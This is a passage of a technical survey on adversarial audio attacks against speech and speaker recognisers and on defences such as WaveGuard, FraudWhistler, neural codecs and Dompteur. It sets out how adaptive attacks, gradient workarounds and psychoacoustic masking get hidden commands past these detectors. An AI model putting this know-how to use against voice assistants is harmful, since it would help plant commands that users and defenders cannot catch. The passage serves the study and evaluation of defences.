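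For DeepSpeech, the thresholds that worked best lay between 0.32 and 0.48, depending on the transformation. An attack that changes only a few letters may stay below these thresholds and go undetected. Hussain and colleagues tested four target phrases, such as "browse to evil dot com", that were unrelated to the recordings. But suppose a caller says "send ten pounds to anna" and the attacker makes the recogniser write "emma" instead. If the transformation restores the right name, the transcripts differ by three characters out of 23, a CER of 0.13, and the clip passes. A service that acts on names and amounts would have to compare those words separately.

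### Three simple transformations

Downsampling keeps 6,000 of the 16,000 samples in each second and fills in the rest by interpolation. This removes everything above 3 kilohertz, including most of a broadband perturbation.

Quantisation rounds each sample to one of 64 levels (6 bits). On the 16-bit scale, neighbouring levels are 1,024 apart, so rounding can move a sample by up to 512. In these tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended DeepSpeech needed a perturbation with an average peak of only 81, so the rounding error can be much larger than the perturbation.

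The filter's cutoff frequencies depend on the recording. The defender computes the energy-weighted average frequency of each frame and takes the median, C, over all frames. Shelf filters, which turn a range of frequencies down without removing it, then weaken everything above 1.5C and below 0.1C. If C is 1,500 hertz, the range from 150 to 2,250 hertz keeps its full strength.

### Rebuilding speech from a compact description

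The other two transformations replace the waveform with a new one built from a summary of the original. A perturbation can affect the new waveform only if it changes the summary.

In mel extraction and inversion, the defender reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, which has no phase. For each frame, M = H·A, where A holds the magnitudes, H the band weights and M the band values. The defender usually then takes the logarithm of M. To invert the spectrogram, the defender undoes the logarithm and estimates A from M using an approximate inverse of H. If each frame has 201 frequency bins, the defender has to estimate 201 magnitudes from 80 band values. Many different spectra fit those values, so any fine detail in the original spectrum is lost, including any that the attacker added.

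The phase has to come from somewhere too. The Griffin-Lim algorithm starts with arbitrary phases and repeats one step:

X ← A · Y/|Y|, where Y = STFT(inverse STFT(X))

Each round turns the current guess X into sound, takes the STFT of that sound, keeps the resulting phases and puts the wanted magnitudes A back. This works because neighbouring frames overlap and share samples, so only certain combinations of phases can belong to a real waveform. Each round brings the guess closer to one of those combinations.

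Although DeepSpeech also computes mel features, Hussain and colleagues found that it gets different features from the rebuilt sound than from the original, because of errors in the estimated magnitudes and phases. These errors destroy most perturbations but leave the words recognizable.

Linear predictive coding (LPC) uses the same kind of vocal-tract filter as Speex, the voice codec that did best in Rajaratnam and colleagues' tests. The filter predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

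x(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + a₂x(n − 2) + … + a_p·x(n − p) + e(n)

For each 25-millisecond window, the defender chooses the coefficients a₁ to a_p that minimise the prediction error e(n). Two coefficients are enough to predict a pure tone, since x(n) = 2cos(ω)x(n − 1) − x(n − 2) holds exactly for a tone that advances by an angle ω per sample. WaveGuard uses twenty coefficients, which can therefore describe up to ten resonances, more than enough to tell one vowel from another.

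Unlike Speex, WaveGuard discards the prediction error e(n) completely and drives the filter with random noise, so the rebuilt speech has no pitch and should sound whispered. A hiss-like perturbation is unpredictable, so most of it ends up in e(n). In a pause, where the hiss is the only sound, LPC replaces it with a different hiss that has a similar spectrum. Random noise as strong as a perturbation rarely has the same effect on a recogniser, so the replacement stops the attack without making the pause any less noisy.

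### Attackers who don't know about the second transcript

Hussain and colleagues tested 100 recordings from Common Voice with four attacks. The first was Carlini and Wagner's. The second used a universal perturbation, which is a single sound that garbles the transcript of almost any recording. The other two were Qin and colleagues' attacks on Google's Lingvo recogniser. One of these hides the perturbation under louder sounds, and the other prepares it for playback in a room. Each cell gives the AUC, then the accuracy at a threshold set on separate clips.

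| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Universal | Qin, hidden | Qin, for playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 88% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| Quantisation | 0.99, 98.5% | 0.92, 88% | 1.00, 99% | 0.93, 95% |
| Filtering | 1.00, 99.5% | 0.92, 86% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| Mel inversion | 1.00, 100% | 0.97, 92% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| LPC | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 83% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |

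The choice of transformation makes little difference against the targeted attacks. The universal perturbation is harder to detect because it only distorts the original words, so the two transcripts are garbled versions of the same sentence and share many letters. Attacks on newer systems can be just as fragile as the targeted ones. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that simple changes to the audio countered its own attacks on audio language models.

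As with MEH-FEST, the test set is too small to show a low false positive rate. Even with no false positives on 100 ordinary clips, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The recordings were also clean enough for DeepSpeech to transcribe. In a noisy recording, where a recogniser's output is already unreliable, any transformation can change the text.

### When the attacker aims at both transcripts

An attacker who knows about WaveGuard needs a perturbation that produces the target phrase t with and without the transformation g. Hussain and colleagues built such an attack by minimising

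L(x + δ, t) + L(g(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is DeepSpeech's loss and the largest sample sets the size of δ. Each search ran for 5,000 steps, and the cap shrank by a fifth whenever both transcripts matched the target.

The search needs the gradient of g, but some transformations don't have a useful one. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a sample usually doesn't change the rounded value. The common workaround is to apply the real transformation when computing the loss, but compute the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged. This was enough to defeat quantisation and filtering. For the other three transformations, Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions.

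In the next table, the cap and the average peak are on the 16-bit scale, where the maximum is 32,768. The share of missed attacks is calculated from the reported accuracy. Mel inversion and LPC had earlier flagged none of the same 100 ordinary clips at the same thresholds, so any errors here must be missed attacks.

| Transformation | Cap | Average peak | Peak relative to recording | AUC | Attacks missed |
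|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | nearly all |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | nearly all |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | all |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 9% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 28% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 32% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 55% |
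| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | all |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | all |

Filtering is almost useless here because it forces the attacker to raise the perturbation by only about one decibel. An AUC well below 0.5 means the two transcripts of the attack audio agree more closely than those of ordinary speech, because the attacker optimised for that agreement.

Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to defeat. To defeat them completely, the attacker had to make the perturbation about 30 and 27 times as strong, respectively, as on the undefended recogniser. At −15 decibels, the perturbation is audible, with a peak over a sixth of the recording's.

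But Hussain and colleagues count a transformation as broken only when the AUC falls to 0.5, and an attacker can succeed before that. With a cap of 1,000, LPC missed 55% of the attacks. Only 72% of the clips in that test produced the exact target phrase, but LPC caught at most 45% of them, so at least 27% of the clips must have produced the phrase and escaped detection. For mel inversion, 53% produced the phrase and 68% were caught, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 32%. Mel inversion is the best choice of the five transformations.

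Making the perturbation louder does not help the attacker unless it also targets the second transcript. When Hussain and colleagues scaled perturbations built for the undefended recogniser up to a peak of 8,000, both rebuilding methods still classified at least 97% of clips correctly.

A spectrogram check could also help by detecting this loudness. A perturbation that peaks at 2,461 would be about 160 times as strong as the faintest hiss that MEH-FEST's threshold can detect, if its samples were spread evenly between their limits. MEH-FEST would still miss it if the attacker left the quietest frames unchanged, and a perturbation built to survive mel inversion may look more like speech than hiss. Combining the two checks is promising, but needs testing against an attacker who has to beat both at once.

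### The record of other detectors

LPC would have looked unbreakable if Hussain and colleagues had tested it only with the workaround gradient. The detector caught every one of those attacks, even with a cap of 16,000 and perturbations louder than the speech, but it caught none at a peak of 2,167 when they used a proper gradient. This result appears in an appendix, but it deserves more attention.

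Many published detectors have looked unbreakable for similar reasons. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten image detectors and evaded all of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. One of the ten was a network trained to label adversarial images as a separate class, much like the audio classifiers trained on labelled clips. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits that weren't designed to evade it, but every attack designed to evade it succeeded, with only 10% more distortion on average.

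Designers then began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, nearly all of which their designers had tested this way. The only audio defence among them also compares two transcripts. It transcribes the first part of a clip separately and checks the result against the start of the full transcript, on the theory that a perturbation depends on the whole recording.

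The check's designers had reported that attackers sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of a faulty attack, because an attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed eventually. They optimised the transcript of the full clip together with those of its first quarter, half and three quarters. Every attack then produced its phrase and passed the check, and the median peak of the added noise rose only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, or one decibel. The contrast with mel inversion makes sense, because cutting a clip short leaves the remaining samples exactly as the attacker made them, whereas rebuilding the audio replaces every sample.

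*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference to this record and finds that no current defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness. Most of the evidence concerns images, however. Hussain and colleagues argue that speech recognisers are harder to attack through a transformation than image classifiers, because the attacker has to get a whole sequence of letters right, both with and without the transformation, instead of a single label. Their results fit that argument, but they could also mean that the attack is not yet good enough.

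### Is detection easier than recognition?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, the largest perturbation a defence can reliably detect is at most twice the largest it could transcribe correctly.

Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance ε. It accepts an ordinary recording and lets the model label it correctly, and it rejects any altered version within ε that the model would get wrong. From this detector one can build a model that labels attacked recordings correctly up to ε/2:

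1. If the detector accepts the clip, output the model's label.
2. If it rejects the clip, search everything within ε/2 of it for a version that the detector accepts, and output the label of that version.

If an attacker has changed a recording by at most ε/2, the search will find a clip that the detector accepts, because the original recording is within range and would be accepted. Any clip the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered recording, and therefore within ε of the original. The robust detector would have rejected that clip if its label were wrong, so the label is right.

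No one could run this search on real audio, but the argument is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 image detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's reported robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Either its designers had made an unrecognised breakthrough in robust classification, or they had tested the detector with attacks that were too weak.

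The proof holds for any true measure of distance, including the largest change to a sample. If mel inversion stopped nearly all perturbations with a peak of 500, someone with unlimited computing time could build a recogniser that withstands a peak of 250, which is 6 decibels lower but still three times what it takes to fool DeepSpeech. Such a recogniser would be remarkable, so the more cautious reading is that a better attack would beat mel inversion at a lower level than 2,461.

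The argument can't turn WaveGuard's results into an exact figure, though, because an AUC doesn't provide enough information and the proof counts any wrong output as a failure, while recognisers routinely misspell ordinary speech. The proof also applies only to perturbations with a measurable distance from the original. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover adversarial patches on images, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't behave like a distance. A short burst placed before the speech, like the ones that silence Whisper, may well have the same problem.

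Tramèr's proof rules out a simple detector that solves the whole problem while robust recognition remains unsolved, but it doesn't show that detection is useless. A detector can still catch every attacker who doesn't know about it, and it can force the others to make their perturbations louder.

### Many distorted copies of one voice

Speaker recognition produces no transcripts to compare, so a detector measures how the score changes when the audio is transformed. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) transforms the audio with a vocoder and leaves attackers who know the method to future work. In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use several distorted copies at once and test against such attackers.

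They first tested 15 distortions on the speaker recogniser ECAPA-TDNN, measuring how much further an adversarial clip's score fell than an ordinary clip's. Added noise gave the widest gap, 0.68 (scores run from −1 to 1), and the gap was still 0.59 under an adaptive attack. Resampling, filtering and smoothing ended up with negative gaps, meaning that scores fell less for adversarial voices than for real ones. Similarly, WaveGuard's simple transformations had AUCs below 0.5.

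Mel inversion was the only distortion whose gap grew under the adaptive attack, from 0.40 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues had no differentiable version of it, so they approximated its gradient. If they used the same workaround that failed against mel inversion and LPC in WaveGuard's tests, the larger gap is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the defence is strong. They dropped both methods because they were too slow.

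FraudWhistler uses six distortions: noise, reverberation, quantisation, a codec, removal of short stretches of time, and removal of narrow frequency bands. Noise and quantisation each come in two strengths, which makes eight copies. The detector records how far each copy's score is from the original's, how much the results differ between the two strengths, and the variance, range, mean and maximum of the changes. A one-class support vector machine, which needs no adversarial examples for training, then draws a boundary around the values typical of ordinary recordings.

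| Task | FraudWhistler, attacks caught | WaveGuard, attacks caught | FraudWhistler, ordinary clips accepted | WaveGuard, ordinary clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying one speaker | 87.8% | 80.6% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| Choosing from a fixed group | 86.2% | 69.0% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Choosing from a group or rejecting | 94.0% | 86.0% | 92.7% | 94.7% |

Wang and colleagues report 98.7% accuracy on adversarial clips, but that figure also counts attacks that the detector missed and that then failed to fool the recogniser. Between 17% and 23% of the attacks failed even without a defence. The false alarm rate is the more serious weakness. Rejecting 6% or 7% of ordinary clips would annoy a bank's customers every day and make the few real alarms hard to find among the false ones.

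For the adaptive attack, Wang and colleagues optimised the score of the original clip and all the distorted versions together. About 75% of attacks succeeded when the perturbation was large enough to bring the signal-to-noise ratio to just under 15 decibels. They argue that people would notice such clips, and asked 31 volunteers to judge 60 clips each. As attacks get louder, FraudWhistler becomes less accurate and listeners become more accurate. The quoted worst case of 84% is the point where their accuracy is equal.

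That guarantee holds only if someone is listening, and usually no one is when a customer logs in by voice. The volunteers also appear to have heard only adversarial clips. If so, anyone who called every clip suspicious would have scored 100%. Travers and colleagues' listeners also heard ordinary noisy recordings, and they rejected nearly half of those.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound with a trained network, which gives a defender another way to rebuild audio from a compact description. The network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, then replaces the list with the nearest entry in a codebook. Each further codebook approximates the error left by the ones before it.

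An example with single numbers instead of lists shows how the codec removes small perturbations but enlarges those that cross a boundary between codebook entries. Suppose the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2. For an input of 0.73, the nearest first entry is 0.5, which leaves 0.23. The nearest second entry is 0.2, so the codec outputs 0.7. If a perturbation raises the input to 0.74, the output is still 0.7. If it raises the input to 0.76, the nearest first entry is 1 and the second codebook supplies −0.2, so the output is 0.8. A change of 0.03 in the input has become a change of 0.1 in the output.

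*Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) uses this to detect attacks on speaker verification. A codec called DAC gave the best results, and the paper says the codebooks filter out small perturbations. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) put codecs in front of a recogniser as a filter and asked how long the protection lasts. They used attacks designed to cause any error, not to produce a particular phrase.

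On the base version of Whisper, an attack with a cap of 0.001 (on a scale from −1 to 1) raised the word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. When the attacker didn't know about the codec, MP3 and Opus lowered the rate to about 19%, DAC and EnCodec to about 11%, and Mimi to 8.9%. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attack.

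Prescott and colleagues then ran a standard adaptive attack with the workaround gradient. At five times the cap, the error rate behind all three neural codecs was only about 7%. The attack looked suspect because an informed attacker with a much larger budget had done less damage than an uninformed one. Measurements confirmed that the attack had barely changed the loss it was optimizing.

The replacement used by Prescott and colleagues blends all the entries in a codebook during the search, giving the nearest entry the most weight and increasing that weight as the search goes on. The blend changes smoothly, so it has a gradient. Error rates rose substantially with few or a moderate number of codebooks, and the moderate number lost most of its advantage. The final test always used the real codec, so these were real failures. They didn't tune the method for each codec, so a determined attacker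 could probably do better.

### The price of a second opinion

MEH-FEST takes 3.4 milliseconds per clip. On the processor that Hussain and colleagues used, DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds to produce a transcript, mel inversion took 0.57 seconds and LPC took 0.78 seconds. WaveGuard with mel inversion adds about 3.1 seconds of computation per clip, about 900 times as much as MEH-FEST, although the two ran on different machines. At these speeds, a million clips would take one machine about 36 days with WaveGuard and about an hour with MEH-FEST. If a defender has spare capacity to produce both transcripts at the same time, the transformation is the only added wait for the user.

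The transformation can also take far longer than that. Wang and colleagues found that Griffin-Lim inversion added 295 times their system's original running time. They report 3.4 milliseconds of overhead for FraudWhistler itself, but this seems to cover only making the copies and classifying the scores. The recogniser takes 179 milliseconds per clip, so scoring eight copies one after another would add 1.4 seconds.

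A voice assistant could measure the spectrogram of every clip it receives and make a second transcript only when the first contains a command to pay someone, unlock a door or open a web page. If that applies to one clip in a hundred, the 36 days fall to less than nine hours. An attack that only suppresses or garbles the transcript would never trigger the second check, so the assistant would need another way to catch it.

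## Perturbations shaped to stay below the threshold of hearing

An attacker can make a perturbation inaudible without making it very quiet, by putting it where the recording drowns it out. Such a perturbation can be strong during loud speech and nearly absent in the pauses, so a defender who looks for hiss in the pauses may find none.

### How one sound hides another

In a silent room, a person hears a tone only if it exceeds the threshold in quiet, which is lowest at a few kilohertz and rises steeply towards both ends of the hearing range. A louder sound raises this threshold at nearby frequencies and hides quieter sounds there, an effect called frequency masking. In temporal masking, the louder sound hides quieter ones for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it stops, because hearing needs time to recover. It can also hide sounds that occur very shortly before it starts. MP3 encoders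 use masking to decide what to discard.

The masking threshold is the level that an added sound must exceed before people can hear it over the recording. A computer can calculate it for every cell of a spectrogram, meaning one frequency bin in one frame. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe the steps for frequency masking:

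1. Take the STFT of the recording and convert it to decibels.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest cells within half a Bark, a unit of frequency based on hearing. One Bark is about 160 hertz wide near 1,000 hertz and more than 1,000 hertz wide near 7,000.
3. Work out how much each masker hides on either side of its own frequency.
4. Add the effects of all the maskers to the threshold in quiet.

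The table applies a standard rule for the third step to a single 80-decibel tone at 1,000 hertz. The rows are one Bark apart.

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 715 Hz | 5 dB | 18 dB |
| 850 Hz | 4 dB | 45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 72 dB |
| 1,165 Hz | 3 dB | 59 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 dB | 47 dB |

At 1,000 hertz, a sound added to a tone can have nearly 40% of the tone's amplitude and still go unheard. The threshold of hearing falls more slowly at frequencies above the tone than at those below it. This helps the attacker because the strongest parts of a vowel are at low frequencies and can hide changes at higher ones.

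A file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it, so the attacker has to assume a volume. Qin and colleagues set the peak level to 96 decibels, which is very loud. At a normal volume, more of the perturbation falls below the threshold in quiet than they assumed. But someone who cuts out a pause and amplifies it may hear sound that falls below the calculated threshold.

### Two ways to stay under the threshold

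In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked a speech recogniser built with Kaldi. They had full knowledge of the model and calculated the hearing threshold once, from the original recording. At each step of the search, they multiplied the gradient in each cell by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrank as the perturbation approached the threshold and reached 0 there. A second factor gave more weight to cells where the threshold was high.

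The strict limit made the attack much harder, so Schönherr and colleagues let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a margin. In this table, the word error rate compares the recogniser's output with the attacker's phrase, so a low rate means a successful attack. The rate can exceed 100% when the output contains many extra words. The last column averages the excess across all cells, counting those below the threshold as zero. All results are for speech after 500 steps.

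| Margin | Word error rate | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold applied | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Even with no margin, the perturbations stayed close to the threshold but exceeded it in places, partly because a change in one frequency bin also affects its neighbours. A longer search of up to 5,000 steps improved the results, with at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeding at each of the three margins tested, including zero.

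Schönherr and colleagues also used Kaldi to find which moments of the recording best suited each sound of the target phrase. At a margin of 20 decibels, this cut the word error rate from 64.3% to 36.4% and the excess from 7.0 to 5.5 decibels.

Qin and colleagues attacked Google's Lingvo recogniser, also with full knowledge of the model. They added a penalty to the loss:

L(f(x + δ), t) + α · average of max(p − θ, 0) over all cells

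Here p is the level of the perturbation in a cell, θ is the masking threshold and α sets the weight of the penalty. A cell adds no penalty as long as p stays below θ, however much energy the cell contains.

Qin and colleagues began with an ordinary faint perturbation, because starting with the penalty proved difficult. They then removed the cap on the size of the perturbation's samples and used the penalty instead. They raised α while the attack was working and lowered it when the attack failed. All 1,000 of their clips produced exactly the target sentence.

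### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues compared their clips with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method, which limits only the largest sample of the perturbation. They recruited 80 listeners online and excluded three who failed control questions.

| Test | Untouched | Masked | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
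| Chose the original as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so a listener who hears only one clip has little basis for telling whether it was altered. When listeners could hear both versions, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also became slightly better at spotting the altered clips during the test.

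In listening tests by Schönherr and colleagues, the perturbation left the words as clear as before, but some listeners could hear it. The tests took place in a soundproofed room, with headphones. The 22 people who transcribed the clips got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation on its own. When 27 others rated the sound quality of several versions side by side, they usually scored the original higher. The masked versions often scored about as well in only one of nine sets, a recording of birdsong.

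Both attacks fed files directly to the recogniser. In simulated rooms, Qin and colleagues' masked clips never worked. A version designed to survive reverberation succeeded about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same test. Later researchers also tried to make perturbations that were hard to hear and survived playback. *Imperio* (2019) describes perturbations that survive playback in real rooms and can be made with or without hearing thresholds. *Disappeared Command* (2022) uses both frequency and temporal masking in an attack meant for playback.

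### A perturbation that follows the speech

When an attacker limits only the perturbation's peak amplitude, the limit is the same in a pause as in a vowel, and the perturbation can spread over the whole clip as a steady hiss. A masking threshold changes with the speech. During a vowel it can be tens of decibels above the threshold in quiet, the faintest level a listener can hear in silence, and in a long pause it drops back to that level. A perturbation that follows the masking threshold doesn't have to raise the noise floor evenly.

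Between 7 and 8 kilohertz, the threshold in quiet is around 4 decibels. If the recording's strongest cell is set at 95 decibels, as in Schönherr and colleagues' calculation, the limit in a pause is 91 decibels below that cell. For a recording whose strongest harmonic has an amplitude of 0.1, noise at that limit would have about a sixtieth of the energy needed to trigger MEH-FEST, the detector that measures the quietest frame. A margin of 20 decibels allows 100 times as much energy, enough to trigger the detector if the attack used all of it in every pause. That is unlikely with Schönherr and colleagues' scaling, which discourages changes where the threshold is low.

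Short gaps between sounds may contain more of the perturbation. Qin and colleagues calculate the threshold over frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, which can include both a vowel and a short silence beside it. The calculation then treats the silence as masked, so a detector with shorter frames might find some energy there.

The perturbation can also be visible within the speech. In the example with the 80-decibel tone, a cell at 1,165 hertz could rise from 30 decibels to just under 59 without anyone hearing the change. The increase is obvious when the spectrogram is compared with the original's, but a defender who has only the altered clip must decide whether the energy between two harmonics came from an attacker or from a breathy voice.

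Testing how the recogniser responds is more promising. WaveGuard's transformations detected Qin and colleagues' masked clips almost perfectly, though only against an attacker who didn't know about the test. Chen, Wang and colleagues made their attack on audio language models imitate reverberation instead of using masking, because they considered masked perturbations easy to filter out.

### Deleting what people cannot hear

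A defender can run the same calculation on every incoming recording and delete whatever lies below the threshold. Schönherr and colleagues tried something similar by encoding their adversarial clips as MP3. This disrupted the attacker's phrase but did not restore the original words, because the recogniser had not been trained on MP3 audio. They expected a recogniser trained on such audio to remain vulnerable, but only to changes that people could hear. *Imperio* also suggested using only the perceptible parts of a signal for recognition.

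Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built and tested such a recogniser, again with Kaldi. Their filter keeps a cell of the spectrogram only if

S(m, k) > H(m, k) + Φ

where S is the level of the recording in frame m and bin k, H is the masking threshold, and Φ is a margin in decibels. At Φ = 0, the filter deletes only what the hearing model classes as inaudible. At Φ = 12, it also deletes sounds that are up to 12 decibels above the threshold, which people may well hear. A second filter removes everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech.

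Dompteur goes beyond post-processing by retraining the recogniser, and this step is essential. Deleting the inaudible parts of clean speech without retraining raised the word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, because the ordinary model had been relying on sound that people can't hear. After retraining with both filters at Φ = 0, the rate was 6.10%. With the frequency limits alone, it was 5.55%, slightly better than the original 5.90%.

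Stronger filtering makes the recogniser less accurate on clean speech. At Φ = 14, its error rate was 7.83%, about a third higher than the ordinary recogniser's. The test set consisted of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud in mostly clean conditions. In a noisy street, deleting sounds up to 14 decibels above the threshold might remove more of the speech.

A defender who can't retrain the model could still use the filter as another of WaveGuard's transformations, comparing transcripts made with and without it. Perturbations that stay below the threshold should have no effect on the transcript of the filtered recording. The comparison would need to tolerate the extra errors that an unmodified recogniser makes on filtered speech.

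### How loud an informed attacker had to be

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked their own system with full knowledge of the model and both filters. They tried to make it transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". For each recording, they ran the search with four step sizes and kept the quietest perturbation that worked. The last column gives the level of the speech relative to the perturbation, averaged over 16-millisecond segments, so a negative figure means the perturbation was stronger.

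| Recogniser and attack | Successful attacks | Speech relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, no masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
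| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The original masked attack never worked against Dompteur, because the filter deletes the cells the attack uses. But at Φ = 0, all 50 attacks without masking succeeded, with perturbations only 2.4 decibels stronger than those of unmasked attacks on the ordinary recogniser. Most of Dompteur's protection comes from also deleting sounds that people can hear.

*Dompteur* reports as its main result that attackers had to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average. This is the difference between 8.7 decibels for the masked attack on Kaldi and −15.6 at Φ = 12, but the second figure is an average of only two successful attacks. The result at Φ = 6 is more reliable because it is based on 46 successes. At that setting, the perturbation was 13.4 decibels stronger than in the masked attack on Kaldi and 10.5 stronger than in the unmasked one. That is still a substantial obstacle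 for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

The attack's failures at high margins are harder to interpret. Eisenhofer and colleagues put no limit on the perturbation's loudness, and they note that an attacker can always replace the recording with the spoken command. A successful perturbation must therefore exist for nearly every clip, even at Φ = 14, but the search didn't find it. When Tramèr and colleagues retested other defences, they treated the same pattern as a sign of a faulty attack.

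One possible cause is that the search sets the gradient to zero in every cell the filter deletes, so nothing pushes a deleted cell to become louder, even if it would help the attack once it crossed the threshold. At Φ = 9, successes rose from 4 with the smallest step size to 23 with the largest. Searching with a smoother version of the filter, like the blended codebooks that Prescott and colleagues used against neural codecs, might do better. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that their search had converged, but they also call for new attack strategies.

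Without the hearing filter, narrowing the recogniser's frequency range from 300–7,000 hertz to 300–3,000 hertz reduced successful attacks from 18 of 20 to 11 of 20. The successful perturbations were about as strong relative to the speech at both ranges, because the attacker moved the energy into the remaining band.

Attacks were easier to hide in music than in speech. At Φ = 6, 45 of 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded, and the music was on average 16 decibels stronger than the perturbation. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute this to music's greater variation in loudness, but say that the music clips sounded as distorted as the speech clips.

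They also asked 355 people online to rate six versions of each of six recordings. Which version people heard explained about three quarters of the variation in the ratings, and they take this as proof that Dompteur makes attacks audible. But the six versions included the original recording and one they had deliberately made noisier than any attack. Those two alone could produce a large effect, so the result is weak evidence of how much worse the attacks on Dompteur sounded than the attacks on Kaldi.

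Dompteur does not flag anything. If nobody is listening, an audible attack that succeeds is as harmful as an inaudible one. But a perturbation stronger than the speech should be much easier to find in a spectrogram, so Dompteur could make a separate detector more effective.

### Why inaudibility is the wrong standard

Travers and colleagues argue that research on attacks has focused too much on human hearing. A defender can inspect the recording at every stage before it reaches the model, so an attack that fools only the listener can still be detected. They call an attack "surreptitious" only if it also passes automatic checks, and they give several examples of checks that need very little effort.

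Recording equipment and phone networks usually weaken frequencies just below the highest one that a file can hold, so strong energy between 7 and 8 kilohertz can reveal an attack. To test filtering, Travers and colleagues altered 150 recordings with a genetic attack confined to this band. After 1,000 rounds, the attack cut a speaker identification model's accuracy to 31.3%. Filtering out everything above 7 kilohertz raised accuracy to 79.3%, and lowering the cutoff to 6.5 kilohertz raised it to 92%.

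Another check catches attackers who alter the spectrogram after the software has computed it. The STFT of a real sound is symmetrical:

|X(m, N − k)| = |X(m, k)|

Most programs discard the redundant half of the spectrogram, but Vggvox keeps it. An attack that changes each cell independently breaks the symmetry between the two halves, and Travers and colleagues could detect this with one line of code.

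Some attacks can also be spotted just by looking at the spectrogram. The Kenansville attack removes parts of the speech that people would not miss. One of its published samples, viewed in the free audio editor Audacity, shows missing patches and unusually bright high frequencies. Travers and colleagues say that such brightness doesn't prove an attack by itself, but could confirm a suspicion raised by something else, such as unusual activity on a bank account.

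They then considered attackers who know about these checks. An attacker can evade the symmetry test by making the same change in both halves of the spectrogram, but this doubled the perturbation needed. To evade a defender who compares spectrograms, they used their penalty on spectral changes, which halved those changes. Listeners with brief training called the resulting clips abnormal about as often as those from the unpenalised attack, and rated them normal nearly as often as clean recordings. The penalty helped only with small perturbations, and it made the spectral change bigger once the perturbation's largest sample passed about 0.001.

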